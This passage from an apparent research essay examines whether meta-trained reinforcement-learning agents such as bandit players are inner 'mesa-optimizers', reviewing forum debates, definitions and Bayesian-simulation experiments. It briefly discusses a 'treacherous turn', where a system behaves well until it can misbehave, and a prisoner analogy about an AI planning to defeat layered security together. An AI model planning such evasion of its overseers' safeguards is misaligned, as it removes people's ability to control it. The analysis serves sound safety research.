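Another consideration is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, and much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves anything. In the illustration above, suppose that any search at all takes 50 bits to set up, so that *f*(*x*) = 50 + *x*² whenever *x* is above 0. With 14 instances, stored responses still score higher, at 7.14 bits to 7.07. With 15, search scores higher, at 7.07 to 6.67, but only if training puts all the available bits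 into search. A network with a single bit of search would get 4.27, worse than one with none. Small steps from stored responses toward search would therefore lower the score at first, and gradient descent might never reach the higher-scoring search.

The comparison with evolution is weaker here too. Evolution selects DNA, which determines a brain's structure only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues think this bottleneck may favor compact procedures such as search. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each weight directly.

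A later essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. It argues that the case for inner search is much weaker when every program under consideration uses a fixed amount of computation and nothing selects strongly for short descriptions, as in modern deep learning. A recurrent bandit player meets both conditions, and any operations it uses to compare candidates are unavailable for a better stored rule.

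Recent restatements of the view tend to describe the pressures toward search and omit those against it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning make mesa-optimization "likely in capable systems". They add that encoding a policy directly for varied environments would take exponentially more parameters than a compact search. They don't consider the computation that search needs at run time, or the difficulty of reaching a search algorithm by small steps. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is more guarded. It says that a model facing a wide variety of inputs can gain by searching for a good answer instead of memorizing one for each, and that this could happen in next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning. Neither work offers new evidence about what happens inside a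 meta-trained agent.

### The debate of August 2020

In August 2020, a post by Adam Scholl on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, led many readers to take meta-RL as evidence that inner optimizers already existed. For the post, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Scholl had taken notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, director of neuroscience research at the AI company DeepMind, and on a 2018 paper from Botvinick's group. The group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, without meaning to design a meta-learning algorithm. A second learning algorithm then emerged, as Botvinick put it, "like out of thin air". By Scholl's account, the group concluded that three conditions were enough for this to happen: a system with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its weights, and a sequence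 of similar inputs. Scholl took Botvinick to be saying that learning algorithms have a strong tendency to produce other learning algorithms.

The 2018 paper linked this to the brain. In one experiment, monkeys looked at one of two images to earn juice, and the chances of a reward changed from time to time. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, seemed to compute the value of each option from recent choices and rewards. Botvinick's group trained a network on a simulated version of the task. It performed about as well as the monkeys, it contained units that also seemed to encode expected values, and it kept improving after the researchers fixed its weights. The units are more interesting than the improvement because an optimizer needs some way to score its options. But a Bayesian player also calculates expected values from its counts, so the finding fits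 both accounts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on Scholl's post, drew the conclusion that made the post popular. He wrote that learning with frozen weights was "evidence for mesa-optimization being likely and hard to avoid". He became less sure after the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts such behavior. Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, objected that the network might be following a very simple rule. 90% of the time, it could pick the image that had given the best reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it could pick a random image. It could do this without considering and evaluating possible actions.

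One commenter replied to Wichers that such a rule would play worse than these networks should, and would need only a single neuron to keep track of the winning option. The commenter added that researchers in the field usually credit the networks with amortized Bayesian inference. This is a fair reply to the charge that the networks are crude, but it relies on the account that rivals the inner-optimizer view.

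Scholl defended the post by pointing out that the researchers themselves had been surprised by the result and had treated it as a discovery. He couldn't put this down to ignorance, since all but one of them had already co-authored papers on machine learning. Duan's group, who also knew the field well, had described a similar set-up in similar words. Two expert groups therefore thought "learning algorithm" was the right term for what they saw, but this doesn't establish that the algorithm searches, which neither group had claimed in the passages at issue.

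Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, was among those who agreed with the criticism. In a comment on the post, he said he had upvoted it although none of it was new. He thought the results were no evidence about the models' internal structure, and so weren't really evidence about mesa-optimization. This follows from the paper's definition, under which only a system's internal structure makes it an optimizer. Wang's and Duan's experiments had measured how much reward the networks obtained. The paper describes their work as "the closest" to producing mesa-optimizers, which is compatible with Hubinger's comment because work can come closest without producing one. The footnote that credits Duan with a demonstration is harder to reconcile with the comment.

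### Hubinger's argument that the network must do the learning

Hubinger did think that something general followed from the way reinforcement learning works. He set it out in an exchange with Vladimir Mikulik, who had co-written the 2019 paper and went on to lead the 2020 study of Bayes-optimal agents. The exchange is in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, a page of the same forum. Hubinger's argument runs:

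1. Suppose that no practical algorithm can come close to the best policy without carrying out a certain operation on what it has observed so far.
2. Either the trained network or the training algorithm then has to carry out that operation.
3. The training algorithm can't do it in time, because it learns from an action only after the network has taken it.
4. The network must therefore do it. If acting well requires learning, the network has to do the learning.

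In the bandit, an agent that has lost three times on the left arm should take those losses into account when choosing its fourth pull. If training adjusts the weights only between machines, the losses can affect that choice only through the hidden state.

Mikulik doubted that the timing of updates was the real reason. A training algorithm can update the weights after every observation, and Mikulik expected that a recurrent network trained this way on bandits would still learn to learn. Mikulik's preferred explanation was that gradient descent is bad at counting. Playing bandits well requires tracking sufficient statistics. The hidden state can move straight to a new count, but gradient updates change the weights only slightly at a time, and nothing guarantees that these changes correspond to adding one to a count.

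Mikulik also suggested that they stop using the word "learning", since it covered too much. Hubinger replied that he had kept the word vague on purpose, because the argument holds for any kind of response to new information. For example, a language model has to infer from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but said that a task can require such learning without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

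The argument is sound but limited by its generality, since the operation in step 1 could be a search through candidate strategies or just adding one to a tally. Hubinger agreed that the meta-trained agents of the time probably did not predict the rewards of different actions and choose the best. When Mikulik asked what he meant by a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger answered that he meant something "mechanistically implementing search". He probably wouldn't count a collection of heuristics unless they guided something like a planning process. By that standard, his argument shows that a network must adapt, but not that it is a mesa-optimizer.

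### Ordinary reinforcement learning as meta-RL

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that agents can adapt in their hidden states without being deliberately meta-trained, which would make inner optimizers a concern for much more of the field. It lists four ingredients that make an agent of the RL² type: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, persistent memory, and training on a distribution of tasks. Most games and robotics environments provide the first two. Memory is useful in any environment that the agent can't fully see, and even a network without memory can learn to store information in its surroundings.

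Conjecture maintains that almost every task has the fourth ingredient, even though it seems to set meta-RL apart. An agent solving a single maze may start from a random position, so it needs a policy for every starting point. If it chooses its actions partly at random, it can also reach the same spot by many routes, with a different memory each time, and its policy has to handle every case. Conjecture calls this argument "somewhat pedantic" and uses it to show that there is no sharp line between meta-RL and an agent that adapts during a task.

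It does establish that much, which is a reason not to treat the agents in Wang's and Duan's papers as exotic, but it doesn't make search more likely. Random starting points in one maze are nominally a distribution of tasks, but they hardly need completely distinct policies, so they add little to *N* in the 2019 model. Conjecture also uses a looser standard than the 2019 definition when it calls RL² a form of learned optimization, because it counts any learned reinforcement learning algorithm as an optimizer. It accepts that RL² is not the danger in itself. It is concerned about agents that have learned to search or plan, and it finds only "weak indications" that larger RL² agents will do so. These include some behavioral signs of planning in trained agents and the evidence that the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, works like an RL² system.

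Conjecture considers a third, theoretical indication the most convincing. It takes from Ortega's work on the Bayesian view a formula for the action probabilities that training is supposed to approximate:

*P*(*a* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*a* | ψ, *h*) *P*(ψ | *h*)

Here *h* is the history so far, ψ is a possible task, and *P*(*a* | ψ, *h*) is the probability that *a* is the best action if the task is ψ. The sum runs over all possible tasks. An agent can't go through them all, so it might learn to sample a few likely ones, work out the best action in each, perhaps by predicting consequences, and choose the action that does best across the sample. Those steps resemble planning, but Conjecture allows that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum in one go.

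The formula is the right target for imitating an informed expert, not for an agent trained on reward. Imitating such an expert gives an agent no reason to explore. In the earlier two-pull game, the known arm is better in 55% of the possible games and also has the higher average reward. With a large enough sample, an agent that planned the way Conjecture sketches would therefore take the known arm first, although the best strategy starts with the unknown one.

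Conjecture could instead base its argument on the Bellman equation, which does compare actions by their consequences, including what the agent will learn from them. But a network can also just store the results of that comparison, as the three instructions for the two-pull game do.

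## The view that the answer depends on what is meant by optimization

A network that stores the results of a look-ahead will play the same way as one that repeats the look-ahead before every pull. Some researchers conclude that there is no single answer to whether a meta-trained agent is an optimizer, because people mean different things by "optimizer". Others replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. These positions are easier to compare using a single example, a bandit game somewhat longer than the two-pull one.

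### Three players with identical play

The game has two arms and 20 pulls, and each arm's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Three players always make the same choices:

- The table program counts the wins and losses on each arm and looks up its next pull in a table. Before the last pull the four counts add up to at most 19, which leaves 8,855 possible combinations, so 8,855 entries cover every decision in the game.
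- The look-ahead program keeps the same counts but has no table. Before every pull it solves the Bellman equation for the rest of the game and takes the arm with the higher expected total.
- The third player is a meta-trained network. Suppose that training went so well that it picks the same arm as the two programs in every situation.

The two programs choose the same pulls because the table stores the look-ahead program's choices. But only the look-ahead program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, because it compares possible pulls by their expected payout, and that objective is written into its code. Hubinger and colleagues state that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

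We can't tell which program the network resembles by watching it play. We could tell the two programs apart by timing them, because the look-ahead program has to evaluate 8,855 situations before the first pull, 715 before the eleventh and one before the last. Timing the network wouldn't help, because a standard recurrent network does the same amount of arithmetic at every step, whatever it is computing.

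Other programs fall in between. The look-ahead before the first pull already covers every situation the game can reach, so a program could search once per game, save the results, and look up its choices for the other 19 pulls. Another program could store the expected total for each arm instead of the choice, and pick the arm with the larger total each time. It would compare two options by a score without looking ahead.

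*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, a post by Matthew Barnett, discusses a similar case of a small network that moves around a grid collecting keys. From outside, it seems to compare its options by how many keys they bring. In Barnett's account, it simply goes toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise moves along the wall. The only selection happens at the end, when the network takes the action with the highest output. Barnett sees no reason to call this an optimizer. The 2019 definition sets no threshold for how much search must contribute to a system's output.

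### Shah's deflationary argument

Scholl's August 2020 post presented meta-RL as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization. Rohin Shah replied that one can predict, before running any experiment, that the trained network will respond to past rewards. The payout chances are hidden, so the best policy has to keep track of past rewards and act on them, and reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one.

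Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong, which has to use the ball's position to choose its moves. Nobody finds that remarkable. But researchers have long called methods for playing bandits "learning algorithms", so when a network's choices in a bandit task depend on its observations in the same ordinary way, it sounds as if a second learner has appeared. Shah accepted the label but objected to readers changing their minds about inner optimizers because of it.

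Shah considered the bandit results "~zero evidence" for mesa-optimization, if the term means that the weights encode a search. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the network searches should still think so after learning that it plays well, because a network of stored responses would also play well.

If the term covers any learning with fixed weights, the results are uninformative for a different reason. Scholl had joked about being a "search panpsychist", who sees search nearly everywhere. Shah answered that under such a broad definition, every generally intelligent agent trained by deep reinforcement learning would be a mesa-optimizer, because general intelligence requires learning quickly. The probability that such an agent is a mesa-optimizer would be about 1 before any experiment, so no result could raise it.

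Scholl replied that Botvinick's group had run an experiment to find out whether their network planned ahead with a model of its environment, and thought that it did. He also found it hard to imagine how Duan's agent could find its way through mazes so quickly without doing something one could reasonably call searching. Finally, he argued that if the prefrontal cortex works like these networks and also searches, larger networks may come to search even if the existing ones don't.

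The first two answers infer a mechanism from behavior. The table program's choices also reflect planning, but the planning took place before the game. The 2019 definition requires an agent to compare candidate plans internally, but an agent in the maze can search for the target by walking down corridors without doing so. Shah's argument doesn't apply to the third answer, but that answer is based on a view of the brain, not on the networks' scores.

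Behavior can be evidence of search in other tasks. In a discussion of the 2019 paper, one commenter proposed a game in which stored responses seem useless. In its one-player version, the player starts with a random string of characters. On each of ten turns, the player adds an A or a B, and a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, turns the result into a new, unpredictable string. The player wins if the last string, written in binary, begins with 1.

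A player who picks letters without testing them wins half of these games. One who tests both letters before the last turn wins 75%, and one who tests all four possible endings before the ninth turn wins 94%. No known pattern connects a string with the right letter, so a network that won 94% of its games would almost certainly be testing options internally. In a bandit, four counts contain all the relevant information, and the best pull is mostly the same for similar counts, so a high score doesn't show whether a network is searching.

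### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try an option, get a score for it and try another, and only its final choice counts. Most algorithms called optimization work this way. A control process gets only one run. For example, a heat-seeking missile corrects its course as signals come in, but it can't go back and fly a different path.

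The distinction between selection and control affects how one measures success. An observer can compare the result of a selection process with a random option from the same set. To judge a controller, the observer has to imagine paths it never took, and there may be no explicit objective to judge them by.

Demski's examples run from a bottle cap, which senses nothing, through thermostats and plants to guided missiles and chess programs. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, with no target stored in any one place. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by a formula. A chess program is a controller too, because every move in the real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through imagined ones. Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition, though Demski suspects that things start to resemble agents earlier in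 the list.

Bandits are one of Demski's borderline cases. Both arms are always available and pulling one doesn't change what it pays later, which is typical of selection. Demski still classes the bandit as a control problem because the player keeps the result of every pull, good or bad. All three players of the 20-pull game are therefore controllers. The look-ahead program has selection inside it, like the chess program. The table program is closer to the missile, because its model is just four counts and its response to them is fixed. Calling the network a controller doesn't settle whether it works like the look-ahead program or the table program.

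The safety conclusion depends on what is meant by optimization. Demski thinks a controller without internal search could be badly misaligned, but could not deliberately plan a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. Demski adds that nobody understands inner optimizers well enough to be confident of this.

By the end of the post, Demski wonders whether selection and control are different kinds of objects or only different ways of analyzing them. The bandit example supports the view that they are ways of analyzing objects. "Control" describes what a player must do in the game and "selection" describes one way to compute a move, so a single player can be an example of both.

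### Mesa-learning and the rainy days

After the debate over Scholl's post, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher searches internally, while a mesa-controller steers toward outcomes using rules more like a thermostat's. Mesa-searchers may be more worrying because they could model the world, including the process that trains them, and make plans about it. Demski also added mesa-learners, trained systems with a learning algorithm of their own. These seemed more worrying than a collection of thermostats, since a reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and produce behavior nobody foresaw.

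It is hard to say where a good model stops and a learning algorithm begins. Demski shows this with a system that has fixed weights and predicts the weather:

1. Rain always lasts exactly two days. The system picks up this rule in training, and nobody would call applying it "learning".
2. Rain can last longer, and a rainy day makes another one more likely. Seeing one rainy day now improves the system's predictions for a wet spell, which looks like learning from a single example.
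3. The longer it has rained, the more likely it is to rain tomorrow. The predictions for a wet spell get better with every further day of rain.
4. The patterns themselves drift. For a while rain and sun alternate, then long wet spells become more likely to end, then the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and one dry one. A system that predicts all this well begins to resemble a general-purpose learner.

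Demski stresses that even the last system may just have a very good model, with no second model or new agent inside it. But a general method of adapting may at some point become easier to learn than all the specific adaptations, and then the term "mesa-optimization" might apply.

The bandit player belongs at the third step. If an arm has paid every time, the player's estimate for it rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 with successive wins, by a formula that never changes. Demski calls this "task location", which means working out which of many familiar tasks one is facing. Demski claimed not to know whether the reinforcement learning examples went beyond it. The 20-pull game doesn't require anything more, because the prior already covers every machine the player can meet. This holds for both the table program and the look-ahead program, so whether a player is a mesa-learner is a separate question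 from whether it searches.

Demski cares about the difference because a system that only locates tasks stays close to what its training covered, while one that learns on the fly has more room to become good at something its designers didn't intend. By this standard, an agent that plays bandit games is reassuring, even if it runs a full look-ahead. Shah thought the difference might be meaningful but was one of degree rather than kind.

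"Mesa-controller" is the least useful of the three terms. One commenter asked which competent policy wouldn't qualify. A suggested fix was to reserve the term for policies that aren't short-sighted, but it didn't include a definition of short-sightedness. In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski nevertheless claims that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. If systems that meet only a weaker definition are just as problematic, prevention methods must work on them too.

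### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, in work done at Conjecture, draws the line according to when the optimizing takes place. A direct optimizer works out its answer to a situation *x* on the spot:

*a*\* = arg max over *a* of *U*(*x*, *a*)

Here *U* scores each possible action *a*. An amortized optimizer learns a function *f* from examples of situations *x*ᵢ and good solutions *y*ᵢ, and afterwards just applies it:

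φ\* = arg min over φ of Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ; φ), *y*ᵢ),  then  *a* = *f*(*x*; φ\*)

The symbol φ stands for the weights. Reinforcement learning relies on reward because it has no ready-made solutions to copy. The table program is amortized and the look-ahead program is direct.

Millidge expects planners and amortized agents to have different safety properties. Given more computation, a planner can search deeper and may do something unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortized agent can only generalize from its training data, so Millidge expects it to stay near its earlier behavior, with fewer sudden changes, and thinks the choice of training data matters as well as the reward.

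The network in the 20-pull game counts as amortized because of how training set its weights. It would still count as amortized if it had learned to run the look-ahead, so the label is less reassuring than it seems. Millidge asks in a postscript whether amortized training tends to produce direct optimizers of this kind inside the learned function.

Millidge is unsure, but thinks the network's architecture is the main constraint on whether a direct optimizer forms. Search needs many repeated steps, and a network without recurrence can perform only a few of them in a single pass of fixed length. A direct optimizer might still form across several passes if information can carry over from each pass to the next. In meta-trained agents, the hidden state carries information over at every step, so Millidge's argument is less reassuring for them.

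One commenter rejected the idea that amortized optimizers are safer because they only model a distribution of solutions, writing, "Everything can be phrased as distribution modelling!" This is a good objection. Suppose the third player had learned only to predict the look-ahead program's pulls. It would be a pure model of a distribution, but it could still get the predictions right by running the same look-ahead. Saying that a network models a distribution describes what training rewards, but not how the network computes its answer or whether the behavior it models is harmless.

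Another commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra computation mostly goes into collecting more experience. The agent then comes across many of the unwanted solutions that a planner would have found, and learns from those that earn reward. Removing these solutions from the data could be as hard as keeping a planner away from them.

### How much searching counts as search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, by Ivan Vendrov, also treats search as a matter of degree. Vendrov places methods that evaluate many candidates at one end and a thermostat at the other, and argues that gradient descent pushes networks toward the thermostat end. Human programmers write searches because short programs save them time, even if the computer has to work harder. Gradient descent instead works within a fixed amount of computation, which in Vendrov's example is at most 50 sequential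 steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions.

The look-ahead for the 20-pull game would fit into that budget, because it works backward through 20 levels with no more than 1,540 combinations of counts at any level. But it would earn no more than a stored rule that makes the same choices. A network with a single recurrent layer performs only a few sequential steps between pulls, so it would have to cut the look-ahead short or spread it over several pulls. Vendrov's argument is therefore most persuasive for small agents of this kind.

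Vendrov allows that gradient descent could still produce controllers, including ones that represent a desired outcome and act to reach it, as a thermostat does with a temperature. Vendrov also allows that it could produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as navigating randomized mazes. By that reasoning, Duan's maze agent is a better candidate for inner search than any bandit player.

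One commenter objected that networks would probably learn a mixture, using heuristics to pick out a few promising options and a short search to choose among them. Vendrov agreed that this may already happen, but wouldn't call the algorithm very search-like if its performance depends mostly on the heuristics. Another commenter asked what an algorithm as capable as a human would look like without any search. Vendrov acknowledged saying little about alternatives and pointed to AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level and probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

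John Wentworth, who expects trained systems to learn search, objected to the definition. Wentworth defines a search process as one that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing options and checking each one is only the crudest way to do this. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and test few complete solutions.

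The look-ahead program is a clear case of search under Vendrov's definition, because it compares options before every pull, but it isn't a general search process in Wentworth's sense. The rules and the prior are part of its code, so it doesn't accept a problem as input. A program that could take the rules of any game and plan for it would be a general search process. Wentworth's definition fits the 2019 argument from compression better, because a procedure is a short substitute for many policies only if it works on many problems, and a look-ahead program that can play only one bandit game replaces only one policy.

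### Whether the label matters for safety

Barnett's main argument for widening the term is that people don't meet the 2019 definition. By Barnett's estimate, a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, and there is little reason to think that the brain scores them against an explicit objective. People can still be dangerous, so a system doesn't have to meet that definition to be a threat.

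In the discussion of Barnett's post, Mikulik was happy to drop the 2019 theory's claim that optimization is a good description of agents. Mikulik wanted to keep its claim that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it in training, because this explains how a capable system could do great harm by the standard of that reward. Shah similarly wanted people to worry about any system that can sensibly be described as pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it has an explicit search and a stored objective.

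Another participant compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on a way out. If the prison has five layers of security that fail independently, and each stops 90% of attempts, Carol gets past all five by chance once in 100,000 attempts. Bob, however, will look for a plan that makes the layers fail together, so he is much more like Alice from the prison architect's point of view. A network that mostly used stored responses but searched ahead when a decision was close would be like Bob, so finding heuristics in most of a network wouldn't rule out a search in the rest.

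Any danger from such a search would come from the objective behind it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, although they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The bandit programs support both doubts. The table program doesn't search, yet its play is fully coherent because every choice helps maximize the expected payout. Conversely, a program could look ahead before every pull, trying to maximize payouts on odd-numbered pulls and minimize them on even-numbered ones. It would be searching without consistently pursuing any goal.

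Whether a system uses search does matter in practice to anyone trying to inspect or change it. Reversing one sign in the look-ahead program, so that payouts count against it, would make it lose with the same skill it used to win. The table program has no such sign, so a programmer would have to rewrite thousands of entries to make it lose. A tool that finds and reads a stored objective could therefore work on one program and find nothing in the other, even though both play the game the same way. Shah raised this problem in reply to the prison example, arguing that a safety method that looks for an explicit objective in the weights may fail on a system like Bob, which is risky but may not have one.

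## Whether the hidden states track Bayesian beliefs

The table program and the look-ahead program in the 20-pull game both keep four counts. On the Bayesian view, a trained network should hold the same information in its hidden state. Mikulik and colleagues tested this in 2020 on tasks small enough for them to calculate the Bayesian solution. The team included Ortega and Genewein, who had worked on the Bayesian theory.

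### Fourteen small tasks

In ten of the tasks, a network had to predict the next item in a random sequence of coin tosses, draws from three categories, waiting times, or measurements scattered around an unknown average. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payouts and two with payouts that varied around an unknown average. For each episode of 20 steps, a program drew new hidden quantities, such as a coin's bias, from a fixed prior.

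The networks were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with states of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained them for 10 million steps on each prediction task and 100 million on each bandit, with ten training runs per task.

After training, the networks' predictions were almost identical to the Bayesian ones. On the bandit tasks, the researchers compared total rewards instead of individual choices, because several policies can be equally good, and again found almost no difference. The ten runs differed early in training but all converged on the Bayesian solution. The networks learned to handle different parts of an episode at different times.

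The team also trained networks without memory that saw only the last few steps, and these did much worse. In some prediction tasks, however, a network without memory performed nearly as well as the LSTM if it could see the whole episode. Near-Bayesian predictions therefore don't always require a hidden state that carries a belief forward.

The reference player in the bandits isn't quite optimal. It uses the Gittins method, which scores each arm from its record and pulls the arm with the higher score. This is the best strategy when the game never ends and each reward counts a fixed percentage less than the one before. The experiment used a 5% discount, but the game ended after 20 pulls. In an endless game with this discount, 36% of the total weight (0.95²⁰) falls after the 20th pull, so the Gittins player explores partly to improve its choices on pulls that never happen. It gives an untried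 arm a score of about 0.76 no matter how many pulls remain. On the last pull, it would choose an untried arm, which pays half the time on average, over one known to pay 55% of the time.

Mikulik and colleagues give the correct equation for a 20-pull game in an appendix, but they replace its values with Gittins indices because solving it naively is infeasible. For the win-or-lose bandits, they could have solved it exactly, since a table of 8,855 entries covers every decision. The substitution probably changes the total reward very little. It doesn't affect what a player has to remember, because the four counts of wins and losses are sufficient either way, and their sum also shows how many pulls remain. But a network could in principle beat the Gittins player, and this would count as a dissimilarity under their measure, the absolute difference in reward.

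### State-machine simulation

To compare the players' workings as well as their scores, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from theoretical computer science. It treats both the network and the Bayesian player as state machines, each with a function *g* that updates its state and a function *f* that produces its output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a function φ from N's states to M's states such that, for every state *s* that N can reach and every input *x*,

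φ(*g*ᴺ(*x*, *s*)) = *g*ᴹ(*x*, φ(*s*))  and  *f*ᴺ(*x*, *s*) = *f*ᴹ(*x*, φ(*s*))

The first equation means that updating N's state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then updating. The second means that N and M give the same output from matching states. Under this definition, two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

Suppose one coin predictor keeps a list of all the tosses, while another keeps only the number of heads and tails. Both use the same formula for their predictions. The counter simulates the list-keeper, with a φ that counts the heads and tails in the list. But the list-keeper can't simulate the counter. The lists heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both correspond to two heads and one tail, so φ would have to turn a single pair of counts into two different lists.

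Real networks have continuous states and match only approximately, so the researchers measured how well each machine simulates the other:

1. Give both machines the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chooses the pulls, and the Bayesian player updates its counts from the results.
2. Reduce the network's state to its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. Keep as many as there are numbers in the Bayesian state, which is between two and four.
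3. Train a small neural network to serve as φ, using 500 episodes, and test it on another 500. Do this once for each direction of translation.
4. Calculate the state dissimilarity, which is the average squared error of the translated states.
5. Calculate the output dissimilarity, which is the difference between the original machine's outputs and those that the other machine produces from the translated states.

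The researchers could translate the network's state into a Bayesian state, and the Bayesian player's outputs from that state were almost the same as the network's own. The reverse translation worked less well. When they converted a Bayesian state into a network state and ran the network from there, its outputs differed noticeably from the Bayesian player's in some tasks.

Mikulik and colleagues believe that the networks' states, like the list-keeper's, are sufficient but not minimal, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may lead to different network states. If those two states are at 0 and 1 on some scale, the φ with the smallest average error will give 0.5 for both. The network may never enter the state at 0.5 in normal use, so its output from there could be wrong.

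The method may also contribute to the failure. To put a Bayesian state into the network, the researchers set the two to four main components according to φ and all the others (about 60 in the prediction networks and over 500 in the bandit networks) to their average values. If a network's output depends on any of these other components, the output will change even if φ has translated the belief correctly.

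### How much the successful direction proves

The successful direction of the test is a weaker result than it seems, because a machine that stores every observation and never summarizes them would also pass.

For prediction, success in this direction even follows from perfect behavior. An optimal predictor's hidden state must hold a sufficient statistic, so a function from its states to the Bayesian ones must exist. (The argument is looser for bandits, since different beliefs can call for the same pulls.)

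The experiment also showed that a small neural network could learn this function from a few components of the state and 500 episodes. That would be evidence of an orderly memory if training had produced it, but in the bandits, the state dissimilarity was often no higher before training than after. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history its own state. A flexible φ can then recover the counts from these states, although the recurrent network has learned nothing. The states also varied along only a few directions even before training, when the retained components accounted for 93–98% of the variation, compared with 88–97% afterwards.

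The trained networks differ from the untrained ones in that their outputs depend on the stored information as Bayesian theory predicts. This result is mostly about the networks' behavior.

In the public NeurIPS reviews of Mikulik and colleagues' paper, one of the four anonymous reviewers couldn't tell how much of the structural result was due to the neural network used as φ. The team replied that a more powerful φ can't make a failed simulation succeed, because no function can map one state to two. That explains why the translation from the Bayesian player to the network failed, but the reviewer's doubt applies better to the translation from the network to the Bayesian player, which worked. There φ has to merge many states into one, which a powerful function can do well.

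Another reviewer called the work "mostly a confirmatory analysis" and asked why anyone would expect the networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems. This reviewer wanted the paper to include rival hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish them. The reviewer also thought the extra distinctions in the networks' states might reflect accidental patterns in the training data, which could lead to different behavior on new tasks. The researchers had tested the networks only on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. They replied that they made claims only about such tasks, and that the theory implies little about internal structure.

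The inner-optimizer view is one such rival hypothesis, and simulation can't test it. The test compares outputs and the states between pulls, but not the steps that lead from state to output. The table program and the look-ahead program keep the same counts and choose the same pulls, so they simulate each other perfectly. They are therefore "computationally equivalent" in this sense, even though only the look-ahead program searches.

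### When a state can be read as a belief

A hidden state is only a list of numbers, so the claim that it represents a belief needs a criterion. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, provide one. To interpret a machine as a Bayesian, one has to supply two things. One is a model *L*(*x* | *h*), the probability of input *x* if the hidden fact is *h*. The other is a map *B*(*h* | *s*) that assigns a belief about *h* to each machine state *s*. If the hidden fact never changes and the machine's updates involve no chance, the interpretation is consistent when

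*B*(*h* | *s*) *L*(*x* | *h*) = *P*(*x* | *s*) *B*(*h* | *s*′)

Here *s*′ is the state that follows *s* after input *x*, and *P*(*x* | *s*) is the sum of *B*(*h* | *s*) *L*(*x* | *h*) over all *h*. The equation is Bayes' rule, so the belief assigned to the new state must be the posterior given the old belief and the input. If *P*(*x* | *s*) is zero, meaning the supposed reasoner was certain *x* wouldn't happen, any new belief is allowed.

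The criterion rules some machines out. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which its belief never changes. If a machine has finitely many states and chance can take it from any state to any other after any input, that is the only one it has. But the criterion often allows several interpretations of the same machine. Virgo and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that counts two kinds of input, which can be heads and tails. Suppose it has seen three heads and one tail:

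- If every bias is equally likely at the start, the counts represent a belief about the coin's exact bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6, or about 0.67.
- If the coin is known to favor one side by 75% to 25%, only the difference *k* between heads and tails matters. The probability that the coin favors heads is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). With *k* = 2 this is 0.9, which makes the probability of heads on the next toss 0.7.

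After 30 heads and 28 tails, *k* is still 2, so the second interpretation gives 0.7, while the first now gives about 0.52. Both interpretations follow Bayes' rule at every step, and the way the machine updates its counts doesn't favor either.

If the machine also makes predictions, they can show which interpretation is right, since a prediction of 0.67 fits one and 0.7 fits the other. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the wider context could also show this, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for. For a meta-trained network, that context is the distribution of training tasks. Virgo and colleagues' definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true, so a network could meet it by reasoning consistently from a prior that doesn't fit the tasks it faces.

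The counting machine's second interpretation comes from a simpler machine that stores only the difference *k*. Subtracting tails from heads translates the counts into *k*, and the translation stays correct after every update, so any interpretation of *k* also applies to the counts. Mikulik's φ translates network states into Bayesian states in the same way. To the extent that φ is accurate, a translation in this direction is enough to interpret the network's states as beliefs. But by this criterion, any machine that remembers enough about its past tracks a belief, including the list-keeper.

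### Agents that also learn to predict

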